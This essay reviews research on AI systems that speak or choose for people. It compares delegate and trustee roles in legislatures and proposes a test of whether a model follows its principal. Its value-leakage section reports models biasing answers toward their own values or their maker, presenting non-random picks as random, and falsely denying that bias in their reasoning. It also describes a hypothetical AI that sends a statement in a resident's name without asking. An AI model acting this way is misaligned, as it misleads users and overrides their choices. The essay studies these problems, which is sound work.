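AI ballots could misrepresent most of the people they stand for and still give a town roughly the right list of projects. When Majumdar and colleagues counted the Aarau ballots under rules designed to give each group of voters a proportional share of the budget, the outcomes from AI ballots matched those from human ballots by about 70 percent. They attribute much of this match to cheap projects, which need so little support under one of these rules that they tend to win regardless of who votes.

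Majumdar and colleagues proposed using models to vote for people who abstain. To test this, they used survey answers to identify residents likely to abstain, for example because they had little interest in politics, removed their ballots and let models vote for them. In a group of 252 voters, replacing 94 of the 126 least engaged moved the result back towards the original. This reversed up to 50 percent more of the change caused by their absence than replacing randomly chosen voters did. But all of these supposed abstainers had in fact voted, which is how Majumdar and colleagues could check the models' votes. People who really abstain may differ from them in ways that don't show up in any ballot.

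No single group was hardest to predict in both places. In the American elections, predictions were more accurate for people with left-wing views and less accurate for white people. In Aarau, the models were less accurate for people who favored projects for the elderly and for politically active residents, whom Majumdar and colleagues consider irreplaceable for this reason. These associations come from particular data sets and don't establish why the models failed. A deployer would have to check accuracy again for its own users and questions.

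### Instructions or past choices

A principal can tell an AI what they want or let it learn from their past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared these methods in a study of 267 American adults. Each participant chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, such as a safe small prize and a risky large one, and then wrote instructions telling an AI how to choose for them. One agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, received the 13 choices. Another received only the written instructions. Both then predicted the participant's choices in 13 new pairs, and participants' bonuses could depend on the agents' choices.

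The agent given the participant's past choices was right 74 percent of the time, and the agent given written instructions was right 71 percent of the time. An agent that knew nothing about the participant was right 65 percent of the time, so most of the accuracy came from knowing what people in general choose. Adding the past choices eliminated about a quarter of that agent's errors, and adding the instructions eliminated about a sixth. Two past choices from the more informative questions were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions.

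Much of the difference came from how people wrote. When Claude turned a participant's 13 choices into written instructions, an agent using those instructions was right 73 percent of the time. The participants' own instructions were much shorter, and they mentioned the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning more often and expected value less often. The test also favors past choices, because it consists of more choices of the same kind. Someone who regrets being cautious with money might write instructions to take more risks, and Ellis and Huang's measure would count those instructions as a poor description of the person.

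Both methods were less accurate for people whose choices violated standard expected utility theory. For example, many people prefer a guaranteed prize to a good chance of a larger one, but switch to the larger prize when the chances of winning each are cut by the same factor. Participants could show up to four reversals of this general type. Each one lowered the accuracy of the agent with written instructions by 4.1 percentage points, and that of the agent with past choices by 2.6. People with less orderly preferences may find them harder to describe, although their choices still reveal some of what they prefer.

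Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 44 percent picked the less accurate one, a rate Ellis and Huang could not distinguish from chance. Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their choices were sensible but based on mistaken beliefs. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on principals to choose a good representative.

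A further test gave one agent both the past choices and the instructions. When the two had led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. Someone who only wants to forecast behavior should rely on whichever is more accurate. A delegate has a reason to follow the instructions even when they predict less well, because the principal wrote them to be followed. If the resident has signed five petitions for new housing but asks the AI to oppose this one, the AI has good reason to check with the resident, but not to write in support.

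### Saying what someone would say

Choosing a lottery or a candidate is much simpler than speaking at a hearing. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained models to write on behalf of particular people. Their data came from 2,290 participants in the United Kingdom, who discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each participant wrote an opinion, and a separate AI mediator drafted a statement that the group might accept. The participants criticized the draft, and the mediator revised it. The models had to write the criticism a participant would have written, given the question, the draft and that person's opinion.

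Jarrett and colleagues argue that a representative need not use the same words as the person, as long as the group reaches an equally good outcome for that person. If g is how strongly the person agrees with the final statement, the representative's failure is the gap

|E[g with the person taking part] − E[g with the representative taking part]|

The full definition takes the largest gap across a set of possible procedures, but the experiment used only one. With models trained on other participants' criticisms, the gap for that procedure was close to zero. Untrained models made the outcomes significantly worse.

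A small gap can mean that the representative is good, or that the procedure barely responds to what people say. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that their mediator tended to disregard unusual criticisms, so replacing one person with even a poor model changed little. By this measure, a person loses nothing when the representative leaves out an objection that would have been ignored anyway. But the resident at the hearing may want an objection on the record even if the council is certain to reject it.

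In one example, a participant accepted a tax on wealth but worried that rich people would leave the country if it was too severe. The trained model with one billion parameters left out this worry and wrote that it agreed with the draft, which captured "the nuances of the issue well". The one with 30 billion parameters also agreed but included the worry. Larger models generally did better, but the judges were other AI models. Nobody asked the participants whether they recognized themselves in the texts, and Jarrett and colleagues say that such endorsement is the firmest test of a representative. Each model also wrote only one short text per discussion, so the study couldn't detect the gradual loss of a persona that can occur in longer conversations.

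### What people assume about the AI

A principal who knows where an AI tends to go wrong can write instructions to prevent those mistakes. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested how well people know this. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine decisions about risk, waiting, generosity and strategy. They then predicted what an AI would choose in the same situations on behalf of a busy user, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no information about the user's preferences.

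| Decision | Participants' own average | Their prediction for the AI | The AI's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35 percent chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

On all nine decisions, the average prediction of the AI's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Participants also assumed that the AI resembled them personally. For each extra token a participant gave away in the first decision, they predicted that the AI would give away about a third of a token more. People who used AI more often were no more accurate. In a later experiment, participants projected their own choices onto other people about as strongly as onto the AI, but their predictions of other people were more accurate overall.

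Politicians also project their own opinions onto voters. When researchers in one experiment encouraged officials not to do this, the officials overestimated support for their favored policies less but were no better at identifying what the majority thought.

He and colleagues use a simple model to show how projection leads people to delegate too much. Suppose an AI always makes the best choice for the average person, and one user's best choice differs from that by θ. If this user delegates, their loss is θ². A user who projects a fraction ρ of their own preferences onto the AI expects a loss of only (1 − ρ)²θ². In the experiment, ρ was around 0.4 for most decisions, so this user would expect about 0.6² = 0.36 of the actual loss.

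People with moderately unusual preferences are more likely to hand over decisions they should have kept than people with very unusual preferences, who notice that the AI is a poor match and decide for themselves. A better AI can also leave some users worse off. If people already overestimate how closely an AI matches human preferences, an improvement may lead them to start delegating before the AI is good enough.

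GPT-4o is an old model, and a model that had read the resident's notes would match the resident's views better than one that knew nothing about them. But projection concerns what the user believes, so a newer model doesn't automatically correct it. A resident who assumes that the AI shares their view of immigration has less reason to explain that view, which leaves the AI more to guess.

### Prediction without permission

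Suppose an AI with access to years of the resident's email correctly predicts that the resident opposes the resolution and, without asking, sends the council a statement in the resident's name. The AI would have wronged the resident even if every sentence matched their views. The resident might have wanted to keep quiet to stay on good terms with a neighbor, or planned to raise the matter privately with a council member. Predicting the resident's opinion on immigration more accurately wouldn't reveal either reason, because neither is an opinion about immigration.

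Majumdar and colleagues recognize this problem with missing voters and propose AI ballots only for people who want to take part but face some obstacle, not for those who abstain deliberately. The town would therefore need to know why each person hadn't voted, which it can't learn from a model that predicts which projects someone would support. Jarrett and colleagues likewise built their representatives for simulations, in which designers try out a procedure before real people use it, and do not recommend them as substitutes for people in actual decisions.

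Permission to speak for someone doesn't depend on predicting their wishes accurately. A patient can appoint a spouse who guesses wrong a third of the time, and the appointment gives the spouse authority that a stranger who guesses more accurately doesn't have.

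## Whose views win when legislators and constituents disagree

A representative who knows exactly what the principal wants may still do something else, and many legislators say they would. For *The Role of the Representative*, Eulau, Wahlke and colleagues (1959) interviewed at least 91 percent of the members of the California, New Jersey, Ohio and Tennessee legislatures, for about two hours each. They used the members' descriptions of their job to sort them into the trustees, delegates and politicos of *The Legislative System*. Trustees outnumbered delegates, but the public may have wanted the reverse. Eulau and colleagues cite four polls from before the Second World War that asked whether members of Congress should vote as their constituents wish or use their own judgment. Between 61 and 66 percent chose the constituents' wishes in three of the polls, but only 37 percent did in the fourth.

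Legislators' preference for the trustee role has lasted. *Institutions and Representational Roles in American State Legislatures* (Cooper and Richardson, 2006) reports a 2003 survey in which 447 legislators in eight states placed themselves on a scale from 1, voting strictly on voters' preferences, to 7, using their own best judgment. The average was 5.04. The answers were somewhat related to behavior. Cooper and Richardson estimated that a pure delegate had a 67 percent chance of holding office hours in the district at least weekly, compared with 43 percent for a pure trustee.

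Holding office hours for constituents doesn't show whose views a legislator follows when voting, though. The political scientists Andeweg and Thomassen complain that members of parliament readily answer questions about their role, but that the answers reveal little about how they relate to the people they represent. A language model's statement that it follows its user's wishes is just as easy to get, and is equally weak evidence of what it does.

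### Two routes from opinion to votes

In *Constituency Influence in Congress* (1963), Miller and Stokes compared House members' votes with opinion in their districts. After the 1958 election, their research center interviewed House members and a sample of constituents in 116 districts. Miller and Stokes then ranked members and districts on social welfare, American involvement abroad, and federal action to protect the civil rights of Black Americans.

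They described two ways voters can control a representative. Voters can elect someone who shares their views and then follows personal conviction, much like Mansbridge's gyroscopic representative. Or the representative can vote for what the district seems to want in order to win re-election. The table shows how district opinion correlated with the representative's votes, own opinion and beliefs about the district. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement in the rankings, and 0 would mean none.

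| Subject | Member's votes | Member's own opinion | Member's belief about the district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social welfare | about 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Involvement abroad | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Civil rights | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

On civil rights, House members' beliefs about their districts explained more than twice as much of the link between district opinion and votes as the members' own opinions did. On social welfare, the members' own opinions explained twice as much as their beliefs about their districts. Members therefore acted more as delegates on civil rights and more as like-minded trustees on social welfare.

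These figures rest on fewer than 2,000 constituents, an average of about 17 per district, and such small samples tend to make correlations look weaker than they are. In *Constituency, Party, and Representation in Congress*, Page, Shapiro and colleagues (1984) used better measures of district opinion from a 1978 survey. They found strong representation on women's issues and on social welfare, where it had looked weak in the earlier figures. Representation was nearly as strong on racial issues and much weaker on abortion and on law and order.

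### Changing politicians or choosing between them

A correlation doesn't show how much weight a politician gives to voters when their wishes conflict with other considerations. The economist Steven Levitt (1996), in *How Do Senators Vote?*, estimated these weights for US senators. A simplified model shows what a weight means. Suppose a senator chooses a voting record x, and that V is the record the voters want, P the party's and O the senator's own ideal. If the senator minimizes

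w₁(x − V)² + w₂(x − P)² + w₃(x − O)²

and the weights add up to one, the best choice is the weighted average x = w₁V + w₂P + w₃O. Levitt estimated the weight on voters' preferences at only one quarter. The party line had some influence, and the senator's own ideology mattered most. With w₁ = 0.25, a 20-point shift in what voters want moves the senator's record by 5 points if nothing else changes. A strict delegate's record would move by all 20.

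Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004) asked in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* whether the threat of losing makes politicians compromise. If it does, a Democrat who is likely to win can vote more liberally than one who expects a close race. But safe Democrats usually represent more liberal districts, so a simple comparison with other Democrats would be misleading.

Lee and colleagues therefore looked at House elections that one party had barely won. Whether a Democrat gets 49.5 or 50.5 percent of the vote is largely luck, so the districts on either side of the line should be alike on average. But the winning party has a large advantage at the next election because it already holds the seat. The researchers used 915 such cases between 1946 and 1995, in which the Democrat received between 48 and 52 percent. They measured votes in Congress with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a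 liberal group that gives higher scores to more liberal voting records.

After a narrow Democratic win, the person elected next time had a score 21.2 points higher than after a narrow Republican win. Much of this gap arises simply because the next winner is more likely to be a Democrat. The probability of that rose by 0.48, and Democrats scored 47.6 points higher than Republicans in comparable districts. Choosing a different party thus accounts for

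0.48 × 47.6 ≈ 22.8 points

which is slightly more than the whole gap. The remainder, 21.2 − 22.8 = −1.6, was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Politicians with a stronger hold on their seats did not vote differently from weaker ones of the same party. In the terms of the title, voters elected policies but did not affect them.

Lee and colleagues don't conclude that members fail to represent their districts, since primaries may already have picked candidates who suit local voters. Their result is also compatible with Levitt's. Their experiment changes how safe a politician is but not voters' opinions, and a senator in a safe seat might still give those opinions some weight out of duty.

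### When voters judge the same law

Most of this research compares votes in a legislature with general measures of opinion, such as polls. In 23 American states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a referendum on a law the legislature has just passed, so legislators and their constituents vote on the same text. In *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 votes by legislators with the results in their districts for 33 of these referendums in ten states.

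Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin flips. The rate is probably higher for ordinary laws, because people mostly challenge laws they dislike. Legislators matched their district's majority 80 percent of the time on laws that voters upheld and 49 percent of the time on laws that voters repealed.

The average combines two very different rates. When a legislator's ideology agreed with the district's vote, the legislator matched the district 92.9 percent of the time. When the two conflicted, the figure was 27.9 percent, so legislators followed their own ideology nearly three times out of four. Where more than 70 percent of a district's voters took one side and the legislator had a strong ideology on the other, only 6.3 percent of votes matched the district. The pattern also held when Matsusaka compared votes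 by the same legislator on different laws, so a few legislators who ignore their districts cannot explain it.

District opinion still counted for something. Matsusaka estimated the probability that a legislator would vote for a law at different levels of local support:

| District voters in favor | Legislator ideologically opposed | Legislator in the middle | Legislator ideologically in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
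| 40% | 20% | 49% | 78% |
| 50% | 35% | 61% | 86% |
| 60% | 50% | 72% | 94% |

An opposed legislator was 30 percentage points more likely to vote yes in a district with 60 percent support than in one with 40 percent. In an evenly divided district, a supportive legislator was 51 points more likely to vote yes than an opposed one. Matsusaka's measure of ideology is based on legislators' career voting records, which may partly reflect pressure from parties or constituents, so the second comparison may exaggerate the role of personal conviction.

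The prospect of reelection made little difference either. Legislators who had won by 40 points were at most about 4 points less likely to vote with their districts than those who had barely won. Those who couldn't run again because of term limits voted with their districts only 1 to 3 points less often, which could be chance. Legislators voted with their districts 17 points more often on laws that made the front page than on laws the leading newspaper ignored, but most of that difference disappeared when Matsusaka compared votes by the same legislators.

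Mistaken beliefs about voters can't explain all the mismatches either. In 2000, Alaska's legislature passed a law letting hunters use airplanes to hunt wolves. Voters had banned this kind of hunting less than four years earlier, so every legislator could look up how their own district had voted. The law passed the state senate by 14 to 5 and the house by 27 to 11. Voters then rejected it in 29 of the 40 house districts.

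Most mismatches arose when a district departed from its usual ideology and its legislator did not, as when Republican voters favored a higher minimum wage. Only a minority came from liberal legislators in conservative districts or the reverse. Judged by presidential votes, legislators and their districts were on the same side 88 percent of the time. An AI that infers a resident's views from their party could fail in the same way. It would represent a conservative resident well until that resident took a liberal position on housing, when the resident would most need it to go by what they said.

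A vote against local opinion may also serve local needs. *Representation When Constituent Opinion and District Conditions Collide* covers 21 prominent votes in districts where constituents' opinions favored one side and local conditions favored the other. Where opinion favored the more conservative side, conditions predicted the legislator's vote better than opinion did. Differences in which party wins these districts explain part of this pattern, so the legislators did not necessarily weigh their constituents' needs, though a trustee might cite such votes as evidence of good judgment.

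### Whether policy follows the majority

Even if most legislators match their districts, state policy may not match majority opinion. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), estimated public support for 39 policies in each of the 50 states. States were more likely to have a policy when more of their residents supported it, but policy matched majority opinion only about half the time. It matched more often on issues that received more public attention. Matsusaka, in *Popular Control of Public Policy*, had found that policy matched majority opinion 59 percent of the time on ten prominent issues. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* confirms the gap with more recent data on immigration and health care.

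Majority opinion also counts everyone's view equally, but politicians may not. Gilens and Page (*Testing Theories of American Politics*, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes to US national policy between 1981 and 2002. For each one, they estimated support among middle-income and affluent people, identified the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. When they analyzed these influences together, affluent people and business groups had substantial independent effects on policy, while average citizens had little or no independent effect.

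Critics have questioned how much this evidence shows about who gets their way. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien pointed out in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90 percent of the same proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their preferred outcome 53 percent of the time and the middle group 47 percent. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the statistical method tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens because their preferences are closely correlated with those of the affluent.

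Gilens and Page had anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that average citizens often get what they want, but perhaps only because richer people want it too. The critics' count of wins and losses can't rule that out on issues where both groups agree. On issues where the groups disagree, the count suggests that the rich have a much smaller advantage than readers often infer from the original result. I find the critics persuasive about outcomes, but they leave open whether policy would change if only the middle group changed its mind.

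### Why a match does not show obedience

Political scientists use separate terms for the two things at stake here. Congruence means that the representative's action matches what the principal wants. Responsiveness means that the action moves when the principal's wishes do. If Y is the action and Y* the action the principal prefers, congruence is greatest when Y − Y* is zero. Researchers usually measure responsiveness as the slope β in

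Y = α + βY* + e

where α is a constant and e is whatever else affects the action. A slope of zero means that wishes make no difference.

A government can have either congruence or responsiveness without the other, as Matsusaka's *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation* (2025) shows with an example about minimum wages. Two places both have a minimum wage of $11. People in the first want $10 and people in the second want $8. Opinion in each then rises by a dollar, to $11 and $9. The first government ignores the change, and its minimum now matches what people want exactly. The second raises its minimum by a dollar to $12, which is perfectly responsive but still $3 more than people want.

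This happens in real legislatures too. Bartels, Clinton and Geer (2014) used presidential votes to measure what citizens want and found that House members had become considerably more responsive to their constituents over 40 years. Over the same period, the House as a whole became less representative because it moved too far left under Democratic majorities and too far right under Republican ones. Matsusaka calculated both measures for each of the referendum laws in each chamber and found that responsiveness did not reliably predict congruence.

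A vote that matches the district's opinion therefore doesn't show whether the legislator is a delegate or a trustee who happens to agree. Both would vote for a higher minimum wage in a district that wants one, but only the delegate would switch if the district changed its mind. The 92.9 percent match among legislators who agreed with their districts is close to what strict delegates would produce, but the same legislators usually voted their own views when they disagreed with their districts.

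A correlation between district opinion and legislators' votes doesn't show that legislators defer to their constituents. Conservative districts tend to elect conservatives, so votes would follow district opinion even if no legislator listened to a constituent after taking office. To tell whether legislators are deferring or just voting their own views, researchers need to keep the same representative and change what constituents want, or at least what the representative knows about it. Butler and Nickerson's experiment with district polls in New Mexico came close to doing this.

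### Changing only the principal's view

Researchers can't give one legislator two different electorates on the same day, but they can run the same AI twice with different principals. Suppose that positions on immigration range from −2, strongly for less, to 2, strongly for more. Let p be the principal's position, m the position that the model's trained dispositions favor, and w the weight the model gives to the principal. As in the senator's weighted average, the statement takes the position

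y = wp + (1 − w)m

and misses the principal's view by

y − p = (1 − w)(m − p)

If the principal and the model agree, m − p is zero, so the miss is zero for any w. A company that tests its model only with users who share the model's leanings would therefore not learn whether the model follows its users.

Now change the principal's position from p₁ to p₂ and leave everything else alone. The model's own position cancels out:

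(y₂ − y₁) / (p₂ − p₁) = w

A strict delegate scores 1, and a model that always argues its own view scores 0. Nobody needs to know the model's own view to run the test, which is useful because people dispute whether it has one.

The tester also has to measure how far the model lands from each principal's position, because a model that follows every change but always lands half a point too far toward more immigration still scores 1. The weight may also depend on direction. If Chalkidis's one-sided requests about immigration count as 2 and −2, and the even-handed ones as 0, the texts moved about 0.9 points for each point requested toward more immigration, but only 0.3 to 0.4 points for each point requested toward less. Testing only requests for more immigration would have made the model look like a nearly perfect delegate.

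The comparison is fair only if the two requests differ in nothing but the resident's view. If one resident is a Democrat who wants more immigration and the other is a Republican who wants less, the model may be reacting to the party label. The two requests should contain the same facts, specify the same length and address the same council. Because a model can produce a different statement each time, the tester also needs many statements from each version. Changing something irrelevant, such as the resident's street, shows how much the position varies when it should stay the same.

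A good trustee would also respond to some changes in the principal. If the resident stopped caring about the city's size, a trustee would reconsider what serves them. To tell a delegate from a trustee, the tester should therefore keep the resident's aims and circumstances constant and change only the stated view of the resolution. For example, two residents might both want slow growth and a fully staffed hospital but disagree about the resolution. A delegate would argue opposite cases for them, while a trustee would tend to favor the same outcome for both because their interests are the same.

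Factual claims need a different standard. If the notes change from the correct figure for the foreign-born population to a wrong one, the AI should not simply adopt the wrong figure, so a low score on such a claim could mean the AI is being honest.

A sycophantic model could still pass the test by agreeing with whoever gives it the strongest cue, which in this setup is the resident. The tester can check for this by keeping the resident's view fixed and changing the council's. A delegate might choose different arguments for a council that favors the resolution, but it should express the resident's opposition just as firmly.

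## Whose values come through when a model disagrees with its principal

Changing only one detail of a request can also show whether a model's values influence work they shouldn't. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) wrote sets of requests that differ only in a detail irrelevant to the question, so every version should get the same answer. They sent each version many times and compared the results. If the answers shift in a direction that suits the model's apparent values, those values have probably influenced them.

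### A bet about giraffes

In a task called Donation Bet, the user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of something nobody has counted, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet with a friend. In one version, the user will donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeds a threshold and to a bad cause if it doesn't. The other version swaps the causes. The threshold is the model's median estimate when no bet is mentioned, so if the model ignored the bet, its estimates would lead to a good donation about half the time.

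Suppose the bet pushes a fraction b of the estimates onto the good side, while the rest split evenly. The share that lands on the good side is then

p = b + (1 − b)/2, so b = 2p − 1

On average across nine such questions, about 90 percent of the estimates from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro landed on the good side (b of about 0.8), compared with 58 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (b of 0.16).

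The reasoning that the models write before answering shows how their estimates changed. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was no more than 40 million giraffe spots. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, assuming 450 spots per giraffe. It then lowered that assumption and got 48 million, which it called "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed". It kept lowering the assumption until it reached 300 spots per giraffe, and its estimate fell to 41 million and finally to 36 million.

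Each revision is defensible, because few people know how many spots a giraffe has, but bias can still come from when the model stops revising. Betley and colleagues found that models tend to reason longer when their first estimate falls on the bad side of the threshold. An AI working from the resident's notes could similarly recheck every figure that counts against immigration and accept the others at once.

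It isn't certain which values produce the bias. When the only stake was that the user and the friend might have to run 200 meters naked, the bias was as strong as in almost any other version. Claude models still favored the user, though less strongly, when the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would pick the charity, so sycophancy may explain part of the effect.

### Investments, job offers and weekend plans

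In AI Bubble, which is closer to something a person might really ask, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower chance when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. A model could reasonably take this as a question about that company's prospects, so Betley and colleagues also had users ask about a tweet that merely tagged a company. The question was whether any company would reach human-level AI with language models. Even then, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were more optimistic when the tweet tagged Anthropic.

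In another task, the user has an interesting job and a better-paid but duller offer, and asks only for research papers with short summaries. Claude Fable 5 cited a well-known paper on how employees can reshape their jobs in 50 percent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15 percent when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The paper tends to make a dull job seem like less of a drawback. Even if every citation were accurate, the reading list would be slanted. A resident who asks for studies on immigration and wages before writing their notes could have the same problem.

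In Choosing Activities, a group of friends in Los Angeles can't agree on plans for the next day and asks the model to pick one of two activities completely at random. The researchers had separately asked each model to rate 100 activities from 0 to 100. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. The correlation fell only to 0.53 when the model had a clock that showed the time to a millionth of a second, which it could use as a source of random numbers, and to 0.14 when it had a coin-flip tool.

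The clock helped so little because models often decided what the time meant after reading it. Claude Opus 4.7 had rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one run, it took an even number to mean the mountain. In another, where that rule would have selected the nightclub, it used a different rule that again selected the mountain.

| Task | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
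|---|---|---|---|
| Donation Bet | Strong bias in Opus 4.6 and 4.8 | Weak bias in GPT-5.6 | Strong bias in 3.1 Pro |
| AI Bubble | Favored Anthropic | No bias | Slightly against Google |
| Job offer | Favored Anthropic | No bias | Slightly against Google |
| Choosing Activities | No bias in Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at maximum reasoning, but bias at lower settings | Strong bias in GPT-5.5 | Bias |

The models may have been steering the friends toward whatever seemed best for them. The models' own preferences explained their picks better than their ratings of what would be good for the user did, but the preferences and ratings were so similar that Betley and colleagues could not rule this explanation out. If it is right, the models acted as trustees even though people had asked them for a coin flip.

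### How often the models disclosed the influence

An AI judge sorted the models' reasoning by whether it admitted the influence, mentioned a possible bias, said nothing about it or denied it. Nobody can tell whether the bet changed any single estimate, because an unbiased model also lands on the good side half the time. Betley and colleagues therefore calculated the smallest number of false denials consistent with the totals. Suppose 90 of 100 estimates land on the good side. The other 10 imply that about 10 of the 90 were uninfluenced, so the bet must have influenced about 80. If the reasoning admits the influence in 30 of the 90, mentions a possible bias in 10, says nothing in 15 and denies it in 35, the first three groups can account for at most 55 of the 80, so at least 25 influenced estimates must have come with a false denial.

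Even by this generous count, false denials accounted for a large share of Claude's bias in Donation Bet. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 often admitted aiming for the good cause. In AI Bubble, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but didn't say whether it had changed the estimate. With the job offer, most models mentioned a possible bias less than 1 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 did so in 58 percent of its reasoning when Anthropic made the offer and in 5 percent when Anthropic was the current employer. In Choosing Activities, models usually presented their picks as random.

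These results are a poor guide to which company's models are most trustworthy. The researchers developed most of the tasks by trying them on Claude models, so the tasks are better at finding Claude's faults than other models' faults. Choosing Activities, which they first tried on GPT-5.4, is the exception, and Claude did best on it. A model that shows no bias toward its maker may also have no preference for its maker, rather than being good at keeping its preferences out of its answers. The effects of company loyalty were small, and newer models were generally less biased than older ones.

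How a developer trains a model may affect whose values come through. Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes the values it should have and discusses the company's mission, while OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on following instructions. Betley and colleagues suggest that broad values could be more likely to leak, but they did not test this. In most of their tasks, the user and the model did not disagree politically, and the user never asked the model to act as anyone else.

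### Losing the persona over a long conversation

A resident who gives an AI their notes does ask it to be someone else, at least for a while. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested how long such a persona lasts. The researchers told seven models to play fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* and the computer HAL 9000, and continued each conversation for more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life, and others were ordinary requests, such as planning a trip to Lyon. At ten points in each conversation, the researchers gave the model the same set of test questions.

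The models gradually lost the character's knowledge and style and more often mentioned that they were AI, and this happened faster when they had ordinary tasks to do. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's traits and toward those of the same model with no persona. By the end, software that looks for distinctive wording found 41 percent fewer patterns separating the persona's answers from the model's usual ones. All the conversations were short enough for the models to process in full, so the changes did not happen because the models lost access to the instruction.

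In the earlier formula, y = wp + (1 − w)m, this is what happens when w, the weight on the principal's position p, falls during a conversation. The output moves toward m, the model's default position. A resident whose views match the default would notice little change, while one who disagrees with it would gradually stop being represented. The study did not test political views, though. A resident's opinion on immigration may be easier for a model to maintain than a vampire's personality, or easier to lose because it affects fewer sentences.

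Larger models drifted less, but all of them drifted. The conversations were longer than 99.99 percent of those in WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations. An AI has little time to drift during a three-minute statement, but much more when it negotiates with a landlord for a month or answers a council's questions all evening.

Models can also drift away from their default. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the internal activity of three models while they played 275 roles. The roles varied mainly along one axis, with fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The models' normal assistant persona was near the consultants' end. Pushing a model's activity away from that end made it more likely to take on a role completely and stop describing itself as an AI. Conversations with emotionally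 vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, moved it the same way without intervention. Coding and how-to questions kept it near its default.

This is consistent with models losing character faster during ordinary tasks, since each request for a recipe or an itinerary cues the model to behave like an assistant. But the assistant persona can also drift over long stretches of such work. *ContextEcho* (2026) found marked drift in 17 of 23 models during long coding sessions, mostly in their tone and how they described themselves.

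A persona can also change because the AI draws the wrong conclusion about its principal. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes assistants that let a passing remark overwrite a preference the user has already established. If the resident mentions feeling sorry for a refugee family on the news, an assistant with a memory might record that they now favor more immigration. But an AI that never revised its picture of the resident would keep arguing for opinions they had given up.

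### What slows the drift

Reminders help a model keep to its assigned persona, and specific reminders help most. For *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. AI judges scored how strongly the student showed symptoms, from 0 to 54, across 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 by the end of the conversation.

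| What the model received during the conversation | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|
| A two-sentence reminder to stay in character | 22–27% |
| The full description of the persona again | 35–38% |
| Instructions about the particular behaviors it was losing | 87% |

The percentages cover the period after the reminders could begin to take effect. Waiting for signs of drift before sending a reminder worked no better overall than sending reminders on a fixed schedule, but using those signs to decide what the reminder should say did help. Even with that help, the average symptom score fell from 26.6 to 18.9.

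The 87 percent figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the model that wrote the specific instructions could see scores for the same 18 symptoms that the judges used to measure success. A comparable system for the resident would need a list of positions to check, such as opposition to the resolution and a preference for slow growth. It could then tell the AI that its last two answers had stopped mentioning growth. The resident would have to supply the list, because if the AI wrote it, the AI's own leanings could affect both the list and the statement being checked against it.

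### Defending a statement the facts don't support

A model may also abandon a role because of what the role requires it to say. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) studies a system in which AI advocates evaluate political statements from critical, balanced and charitable positions. The charitable advocate is supposed to look for what is valid or well meant in a statement. It evaluated 30 English statements five times each, with a fact-check report for every statement. Another model, Mistral Large, then checked whether each evaluation was charitable.

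Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed in the charitable role in 39 percent of its evaluations, and Mistral Large did so in 67 percent. Claude's success depended on how factually sound it rated the statement. When it gave a score of +1, meaning largely plausible, all 40 evaluations were charitable. At 0, for opinions and claims that nobody could verify, 18 of 35 were. At −1, for selectively distorted claims, none of 71 were. (A second count in the paper has 75 evaluations in this lowest group, again with none charitable.)

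The advocate assigned these scores itself, as part of the same evaluation, so the drop is weaker evidence that facts override roles than it looks. An evaluation that attacks a statement will usually also give it a low factual score, whether the facts or the model's politics prompted the attack. Mistral Large gave a score of −1 much less often, in 32 of its 144 evaluations, and remained charitable in 31 percent of those. It also classified its own evaluations, so its lead over Claude may be partly due to the same standard of charity being used to write the evaluations and to classify them.

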